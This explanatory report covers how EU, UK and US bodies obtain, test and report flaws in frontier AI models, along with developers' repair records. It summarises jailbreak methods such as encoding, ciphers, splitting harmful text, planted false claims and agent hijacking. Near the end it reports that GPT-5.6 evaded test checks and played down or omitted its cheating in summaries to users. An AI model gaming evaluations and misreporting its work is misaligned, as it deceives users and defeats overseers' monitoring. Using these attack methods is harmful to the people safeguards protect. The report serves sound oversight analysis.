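The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026, but accounts differ on the day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. The earlier date must be the sending date, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date probably comes from subsequent publicity.

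Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about:

- the safety and security of models, including protection against physical, human and AI-related threats
- evaluations by independent outsiders
- monitoring of models after release

The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Its questions were about copyright and training data, which have little to do with flaws in the models.

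The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that the safety questions went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which says that the recipients included Chinese companies. It also says that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, but Mondaq attributes that figure to the copyright requests. Arab 48 may have merged the two sets, so the number of companies that answered questions about safety is uncertain.

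No stronger measure, such as an evaluation under Article 92, a binding commitment or a fine, had become public by early December 2026. But four months is a short time for such cases. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they revealed any flaw the Office did not already know about.

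### Does a "simple request" need an answer?

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". That phrase has a legal meaning for AI systems under the Office's supervision. Mondaq explains that a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for answering with incorrect or misleading information. The Commission has to issue a formal decision to make an answer compulsory.

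Article 91 does not make this distinction for models. It requires the developer to "supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with "a request". On the wording of the Act, the Commission can therefore fine a developer that does not reply, whatever the letter is called.

A developer that had not replied could still argue that its silence was not negligent, because the Commission used a title that means "voluntary" elsewhere in the same law. Article 91 also requires the letter to warn about fines for bad answers, but does not require it to warn about fines for not answering. The Commission would have the better case, especially if the letter cited Article 91. It could remove any doubt by writing again to say that an answer is compulsory.

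### Who else can alert the Office?

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and give a contact at the developer. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must agree to it, because *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), as reproduced by Springlex, requires a simple majority. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* at the end of July 2026.

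The AI Office opened an anonymous whistleblower channel in November 2025. Staff, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. She writes that they can expect feedback within three to six months and have been legally protected from retaliation since 2 August 2026. An engineer who knows that managers have ignored a dangerous jailbreak can therefore report it with some safety, but may wait months to learn what the Office has done.

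**Companies that build on a model** can complain to the Commission about its developer. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers the developer's duties on incidents and risk reduction as well as documentation. The complainant must give its name, explain why it qualifies and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them, it must first let the complainant comment.

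An outside researcher has no formal way to report most flaws in models. *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024) lets anyone complain about an infringement of the Act, but the AI Office's *AI Act complaints tool* does not cover the Act's duties concerning models.

Products that a developer builds on its own model are a narrow exception, because the Office also enforces the Act's bans on harmful AI systems against them. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered some systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that a system can fall under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, including measures to stop people from getting around them. A researcher could therefore file a complaint about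 a jailbreak that makes a chatbot produce such images if the safeguards are inadequate, but that ban would not cover a jailbreak that makes the chatbot explain how to build a chemical weapon.

Researchers have two possible workarounds, though neither replaces a form for reporting which model failed, how and how often. A researcher who has built a working product on the model might qualify as a downstream provider, but the complaint would have to allege an infringement, not just a flaw. The researcher could also write to a member of the scientific panel, which may include in an alert information it has gathered on its own initiative.

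### What may the Office pass on?

Article 78 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. When the Office uses its powers after an alert from the scientific panel, it must inform the AI Board, so the member states would learn that it had acted, but not necessarily what it had found.

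The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. UK AISI and CAISI test models but do not regulate them, so it is doubtful whether they count as regulatory authorities. If the AI Office discovers a jailbreak that also works on a model that UK AISI is testing, the simplest lawful way to share the details is with the developer's consent.

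Rival developers have no right to the information either. A description of an attack that worked on one company's model could reveal how its safeguards operate, which the company could claim as a trade secret. The Office could probably publish a general warning about a type of attack without naming the company or its safeguards. It could also ask each developer how its model withstands such attacks, as long as it needed the answers to assess compliance. These requests would alert the developers, but nothing in Articles 90 to 93 requires the Office to send them.

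People who help the Office also get only limited confidentiality. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for its proceedings agrees that it may include them when it gives the accused developer access to its file. They can ask the Commission to redact confidential parts, but the developer's outside lawyers and experts may still see the full version. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would harm the person who supplied it more than withholding it would harm the developer's defence.

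### Can 36 people use these powers?

The unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two figures may cover slightly different groups.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. If so, the unit's 36 people amount to between two and seven per company, which should be enough for the paperwork. If 15 companies each updated one Model Report every six months, they would produce 30 reports a year, less than one per member of the unit, although some will be long and incident reports will add to the total.

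Evaluations are more demanding because testers need expertise in biology, cybersecurity, manipulation and the loss of control over models, and they have to repeat their tests when a developer changes the model. The unit could probably run a few deep evaluations at a time, chosen by risk, but not examine every major release. Outside experts would help, though Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models.

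Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would roughly double the size of the unit if all of them joined it. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

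The Office's difficulties go beyond staff numbers. The Next Web reported that in the months before August the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. At that time the Office could only request access. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to set a deadline and fine a developer that refuses, at least for models on the EU market. In the autumn the Office was still working out how to test models from inside a developer. *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on these "embedded" evaluations.

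## What may the UK and US institutes see, and who decides?

UK AISI and CAISI have no legal power to demand a model, a document or an answer, so unlike the Commission, they cannot punish a developer that refuses them access. They work through agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. The developer therefore decides most of what the testers see, although in 2026 the US government also restricted which foreigners could use some models.

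### The agreements

The first US agreements date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set the framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that memoranda of this kind are not legally binding. The institute probably could not have sued either company for releasing a model without sharing it first.

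On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which brought the publicly announced signatories to five. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not list the changes, but it does describe the main terms:

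- CAISI can evaluate models before release and go on studying them afterwards.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.
- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

"Frequently" describes developers' usual practice rather than a commitment. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

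Neither institute appears to have published the full text of a testing agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much notice of a release a developer must give, whether the developer can veto publication of the results, or on what terms an agreement can end. Since the 2024 memoranda did not bind the companies, a developer could presumably have stopped cooperating at any time, or withheld one model while sharing others.

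The time available to testers varies. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI says it did not tie this work to a single launch, so the testers could try again after each change to the safeguards, which they could not do in a test that ended on release day.

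### A second US route, and an end to publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to their models, and it disclaims any intention to create a licensing regime. Agencies in the US and UK were already receiving models before release, so CyberScoop described the planned order as partly formalising a cooperative relationship.

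Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, describes the procedure in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government can share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

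Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still meets the terms. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose the government receives a model on 1 October, the partners on 31 October and the public on 1 December. If government testers find a flaw on their last day, the developer still has a month to repair it before the public release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

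A White House official said the government had completed the detailed framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The order itself makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements (quoted in NTD, 2026, *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order*). It is therefore unclear when the government would consider it "appropriate" to warn one developer about a flaw it had found in another's model.

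CAISI's place in this arrangement is also unclear. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. It also reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. On 30 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter from the senator raising these press reports with Cairncross and another White House official.

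By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

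CAISI still issues guidance. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The restriction therefore seems to apply to test results. CAISI can presumably still tell a developer privately what is wrong with its model, but customers and rival developers can no longer learn this from a CAISI report.

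UK AISI has continued to publish some results, including an April 2026 assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Whether it needed Anthropic's permission is not public.

### What each level of access helps testers find

OpenAI has described in unusual detail what it gave the two institutes in 2025. This is the company's own account, and other developers may offer less.

| What the testers receive | What it helps them find | Main limitation |
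|---|---|---|
| The released product | Software bugs, gaps between the filters, and ways to combine them with a jailbreak | Testers may not know which safeguard stopped an attack |
| Early versions of the model or its safeguards | Flaws that the developer can repair before release | The released version may differ |
| A model with safeguards removed | Dangerous knowledge and skills that refusals would hide | It does not show how hard the safeguards are to defeat |
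| Internal safety documents | Differences between what the developer means to block and what it does block | The documents may be out of date |
| The reasoning of monitoring models | Why a monitor let a harmful request through | The written reasoning may not be the real cause |

**The released product** is the only one of these that an ordinary attacker has. Early access helped CAISI understand how ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, was built. CAISI then attacked the released version, successfully combining ordinary software vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent. Tests of the model alone would have missed the software vulnerabilities.

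OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed. Suppose the normal version of a model refuses all 100 questions about making a virus more dangerous. Testers cannot tell from the refusals how many it could have answered correctly, so they put the same questions to the helpful-only version. A jailbreak of the normal version would be much more worrying if the helpful-only version answers 80 correctly than if it answers five.

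UK AISI also received OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse. If such guidance prohibited advice on growing a certain bacterium, but the filter reacted only to the bacterium's Latin name, a tester who got the advice by using the common name would know that the filter had failed. Without the guidance, the tester might assume that OpenAI had decided to allow the answer.

OpenAI uses models to monitor for misuse, and UK AISI could read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its verdict. If a monitor allows a dangerous request because it classifies the request as a school exercise, the testers can see immediately that this disguise works. Without the chain of thought, they might need hundreds of attempts to find out.

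OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards, and the system that bans abusive accounts, during some tests. This makes rare failures much easier to see. Suppose an attack has to get past three independent safeguards, each of which misses it one time in ten. The whole system fails only once in 1,000 attempts. With two of the safeguards switched off, the third fails once in ten, so the testers will probably notice its weakness within a couple of dozen attempts. (Real safeguards often share blind spots, in which case the whole system fails more often than this calculation suggests.)

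The drawback is that outsiders may be unable to exploit a flaw found this way. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have these tools or conditions. Near the end of the 2025 tests, developing an attack on the full system took so many flagged attempts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack worked. A jailbreak report is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were on.

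OpenAI's list does not include model weights or source code. The Commission can demand both, though there is no public sign that it has done so.

### Who got to test Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access because it believed the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Twelve US technology companies and about 40 other organisations received the model under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

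UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its assessment the week after Anthropic's announcement. It found a significant advance in cyber capabilities but could not say with certainty whether the model could successfully attack well-defended systems. The assessment mainly concerned what the model can do rather than a flaw in its safeguards.

The claim that most European agencies had no access to Mythos Preview is based on POLITICO interviews, relayed by The Decoder, with officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, but had not been able to test it. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the question of whether the office had access to the model went unanswered.

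In May a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, as IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported. By then OpenAI had already given the Commission access to one of its new models. Anthropic's negotiations took much longer:

- **29 May:** Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco. Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which still had no active access when Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* appeared.
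- **June:** The two sides discussed how ENISA could use the model securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.
- **12 June:** The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) cites a copy of the letter seen by Reuters.
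- **2 August:** The Commission's enforcement powers took effect.
- **10 September:** The Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The September access went to ENISA, not the AI Office, and covered a successor to Mythos Preview, though not the latest version, Mythos 5.1. No one has publicly confirmed that the AI Office ever received Mythos Preview itself. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which safeguards are switched on.

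It is hard to know whether the Commission's new powers led to ENISA's access, and the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect, but ENISA's access did not become public until 39 days after they did. There is no sign that the Commission used its power to evaluate models, which is in Article 92, although The Next Web presents the case as an early test of Article 55. Anthropic and ENISA seem to have negotiated access much as a developer and UK AISI would.

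The developer's willingness matters, since ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. But Anthropic was not responsible for the whole delay, because the US restrictions complicated the talks. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the White House eased those restrictions.

UK AISI had been given early access before, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. The reason is not public, and Anthropic declined to comment. The June order also showed that, because British testers are foreign nationals under US law, the US government could cut off their access to an American model even if the developer wanted to continue it. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, but his order to Anthropic was separate from CAISI's voluntary agreements.

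### Developers with no agreement

An institute needs no agreement to test what anyone can buy or download. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the testers can examine little beyond the released product. They can test an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, much more thoroughly. They can run it on their own computers as often as they like, retrain it to remove its refusals and keep their prompts from the developer. They still lack the developer's internal documents, the filters on its own service and the help of its engineers.

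CAISI has used this approach on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cites the work as evidence that CAISI kept testing models under Trump. CAISI's evaluation, published at the end of September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

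The gap is large, but there are two reasons to be cautious about its size. Some of the American models run only on their developers' servers, where extra filters may apply, so CAISI may partly have compared a model without such filters to a product with them. CAISI also assesses international competition in AI, which gives it a reason to emphasise differences between American and Chinese models.

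CAISI does not appear to have said whether it told DeepSeek about the results before publishing them. Without an agreement, the two had no settled contact point or period for repairs. Advance notice could have helped DeepSeek improve its chatbot and its next model, but DeepSeek could not have repaired the copies people had already downloaded. Companies using those copies needed the warning too, and publication was the simplest way to reach them. Publication also gave attackers little new information, because the jailbreaking technique was already common. The case for telling the developer first would be stronger if CAISI had discovered a new universal jailbreak.

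The halt to publication in 2026 matters most for models such as DeepSeek's. CAISI can report a flaw in an OpenAI model to OpenAI under their agreement, but if it finds one in a DeepSeek model and neither publishes the result nor contacts the company, DeepSeek and the people who use its models may never learn of it.

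## What happened when the institutes found flaws?

The most detailed public account of an institute's discovery concerns CAISI's attack on the released version of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's testers found two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. For example, someone who asked the agent to compare hotels while logged in to a webmail account could have lost control of that account.

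At first CAISI thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because of the product's other security measures. After further analysis, the testers got past those measures by combining the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities.

OpenAI says that CAISI reported the attack immediately and that OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" but gives no details and refers readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI does not give the date of the discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the released product had been open to the attack.

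A repair within a day is plausible because part of the attack relied on traditional software vulnerabilities, which engineers can often trace to particular code. The attack's high success rate also made the repair easy to check. If the attack had still worked half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been only about 1 in 1,000 (0.5^10). A fix for a jailbreak that succeeds once in 100 attempts takes far longer to test, so this case is a poor guide to how fast developers can repair jailbreaks.

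### OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in rounds from May to August 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI also built special configurations for later tests in response to the testers' findings.

The first results appeared on 17 July in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards.) Over four rounds, UK AISI had found seven universal attacks. The testers had started with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with the testers, but at that point nobody outside the company had publicly confirmed that the patches worked.

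Other outside testers found less serious problems. FAR.AI, the non-profit run by Gleave, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some but not all layers of defence. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. UK AISI had unusually deep access, so the comparison favours it.

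By the end of August, UK AISI had filed more than a dozen detailed reports, probably including the seven attacks. OpenAI describes three kinds of fix:

- **Changes to the product.** The testers had found settings that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected them.
- **Changes to enforcement.** OpenAI corrected the way it had put its policy into practice, but gives no example.
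- **More training for classifiers**, the models that sort harmful text from harmless text.

OpenAI also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. Correcting a setting can close a gap completely, but retraining a classifier usually only lowers the share of attacks it misses.

The post does not give the time taken to fix any of these reports, or explicitly state that OpenAI fixed them all. OpenAI "triaged" the reports (sorted them by urgency), and "some" led to each kind of fix, so one or two may have led to none.

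According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the work had substantially strengthened the full moderation system, and that by the end only sophisticated techniques could defeat it. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access but does not give the findings, which appear in the companies' posts.

### Anthropic's classifiers

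On 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic published its own account of working with both institutes. The institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave the testers several early versions of the classifiers, models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and documents on weaknesses it already knew about.

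They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks any text that scores above 0.5 for harm, and two versions of an attack score 0.9 and 0.6. An ordinary user sees two refusals, but the tester knows that the second version came closer to getting through and is worth developing.

Anthropic lists five findings, with a different response to each:

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
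|---|---|
| False claims planted in the text could get it past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak concealed harmful exchanges by encoding them | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and similar disguises hid harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
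| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

The last finding seems to have been a flaw that the testers had reported but Anthropic had not yet fully repaired. Anthropic does not date the other four or say which institute found what. It does say that the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after release, so some must have been in products that customers were already using.

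The second finding shows why time to fix can be a misleading measure. A developer can often block a particular jailbreak quickly, but an attacker may get around the block by changing a few details. Restructuring the safeguards takes longer and protects against more attacks. Ranking developers by speed alone would therefore favor those that patch individual jailbreaks over those that restructure their safeguards.

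### How long does a universal jailbreak take to find?

UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced AI systems are evolving, based on two years of testing. The institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, a model answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

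Jailbreaks had become harder to find in at least one comparison. UK AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes, using a method that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert.

Seven hours is still less than a working day for a specialist, and only the first person to find a jailbreak has to spend that long. Once the method is public, others only have to find it and apply it, as the tester did in the ten-minute case.

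The comparison also covers just two systems and one of the best-defended types of misuse. Progress was much more limited elsewhere. In the institute's latest tests, basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems. Jailbreaks for other types of misuse were often much easier to find, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Progress was also limited for open-weight models.

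Safeguards do not improve automatically as models become more capable. UK AISI used attacks from a public competition to compare models' capability with their resistance to attack, and found almost no correlation (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). The institute believes safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into them. If so, a tester's report is useful only to a developer willing to pay for the repair.

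### Cases from 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak of the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. It took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. The Decoder's report on the tests gave the same account.

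In the same card, OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers. It doesn't say this about UK AISI's jailbreak. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release, but its results in the card cover the model's biological and cyber capabilities, not flaws in its safeguards.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that the US government, UK AISI and outside organisations had attacked Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If UK AISI tested these models as thoroughly as earlier ones, they would be the first publicly known exceptions to its record of breaking every system. But the total does not show how many hours each tester spent or what access each had.

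When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again after the US export order, it published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, developed with its Project Glasswing partners. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. This claim is narrower than the one in June, because a universal jailbreak that Anthropic rated below critical would contradict only the June claim.

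**GPT-5.6.** In July OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some of them worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They also appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact, whereas some jailbreaks get past a refusal but make the model's answers worse. The testers again had inside help that real attackers lack, including being able to see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

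By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI was more definite about the findings of four private testing companies, saying it had mitigated all of them before launch. The difference in wording may mean that some of the institute's jailbreaks still worked at launch, or it may mean nothing.

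An experiment of OpenAI's own shows how a developer can repair one attack completely and still have others to deal with. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks:

- With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, against 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill.
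- With the original safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks.
- After further repairs, it succeeded on none.

The final figure applies only to that attack. UK AISI found different ones, and its forecast of more suggests that the underlying weakness remained.

UK AISI also found flaws in how GPT-5.6 behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. In one test, the institute gave the model machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. The model showed signs of anticipating how testers might monitor it, and in some cases it appeared to avoid the checks in more sophisticated ways than GPT-5.5. It often played down its cheating or left it out of the summary for the user, even though it had described the same strategy as cheating in its written reasoning. A monitor that reads only the final message would miss much of this behaviour. OpenAI published these findings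 without describing a fix, perhaps because there is no quick one for a tendency acquired in training.

In September OpenAI said that it now runs regression tests, which try old jailbreaks on new safeguards. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. These figures count only the models' own refusals, before any filters. UK AISI published separate findings on Astra later that month.

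The times in these cases are not evidence of a trend. The seven-hour jailbreak of 2025 concerned biology and the six-hour one of 2026 concerned cyberattacks, which are harder to block because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers. Testers also gain experience and better tools from year to year, so a system that UK AISI breaks in six hours might have taken its 2024 team a week.

### How far can outsiders trust this record?

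Most of these accounts come from the company whose product had the flaw. OpenAI is the only source for the one-day repair, and Anthropic is the only detailed source on its classifiers. The institutes have endorsed the accounts in general terms, so they are unlikely to be entirely made up, but the institutes have not confirmed the details. The institutes also depend on the developers for access, which gives them a reason not to embarrass the companies.

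Developers are more likely to publicize the flaws they repair than the ones they leave open. Suppose an institute reports 20 flaws and the developer repairs 12. If the developer writes a post about only five of those repairs, readers will see five repairs out of five, although the true repair rate is 60%. No public list shows which flaws reported by the institutes remain open, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rate.

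The public record has large gaps. UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, and until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The two companies' posts of September 2025 name only four models whose safeguards the institutes had tested: ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more systems but does not name those in its jailbreak comparisons, so a company choosing a model could not have used the report to avoid the system that testers jailbroke in ten minutes.

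The 2026 accounts do include some bad news, though. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final GPT-5.5 safeguards and that it expected more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. These disclosures were voluntary, and another developer could have left out such findings without breaking any rule the institutes have made public.

Supporters of the voluntary arrangement can reply that confidential, repeated testing finds flaws that no written report would contain. A developer can report only what it knows, and OpenAI did not know about the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Even CAISI initially thought they were harmless, and the danger became clear only because the testers kept working on the live product. If CAISI had stopped testing and reported its initial view, OpenAI might have given the repair a low priority.

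Anthropic also argues that long collaborations reveal more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations, because the testers get to know the system. It says that public bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reports, produce many reports of many kinds, while specialist teams find subtler problems. Developers would probably also be less willing to hand over their classifier scores and lists of known weaknesses if they expected the details to be published.

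This is a good argument for keeping attack methods secret, but not for keeping everything secret. An institute could publish the date of each report, the general type of flaw, its severity and the date of the repair without helping attackers much. OpenAI did almost exactly this when it announced its one-day fix. Publishing a list of unrepaired flaws would be riskier, since it could encourage attackers to look for them, but an institute could publish totals for each developer or wait a few months before adding an entry.

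For now, only one of the public accounts gives a precise time to fix.

| Date | Finder | Flaw | Time to fix | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 17 July 2025 | UK AISI | Seven universal attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Not given; all patched by publication | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | CAISI | Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, exploitable in a combined attack | Within one business day | OpenAI |
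| May to August 2025 | UK AISI | More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Not given | OpenAI, which also relays UK AISI's view |
| By September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Five kinds of weakness in Anthropic's classifiers | Not given; work on one continued | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | UK AISI | Universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | Not given; UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards | OpenAI; The Decoder on UK AISI's tests |
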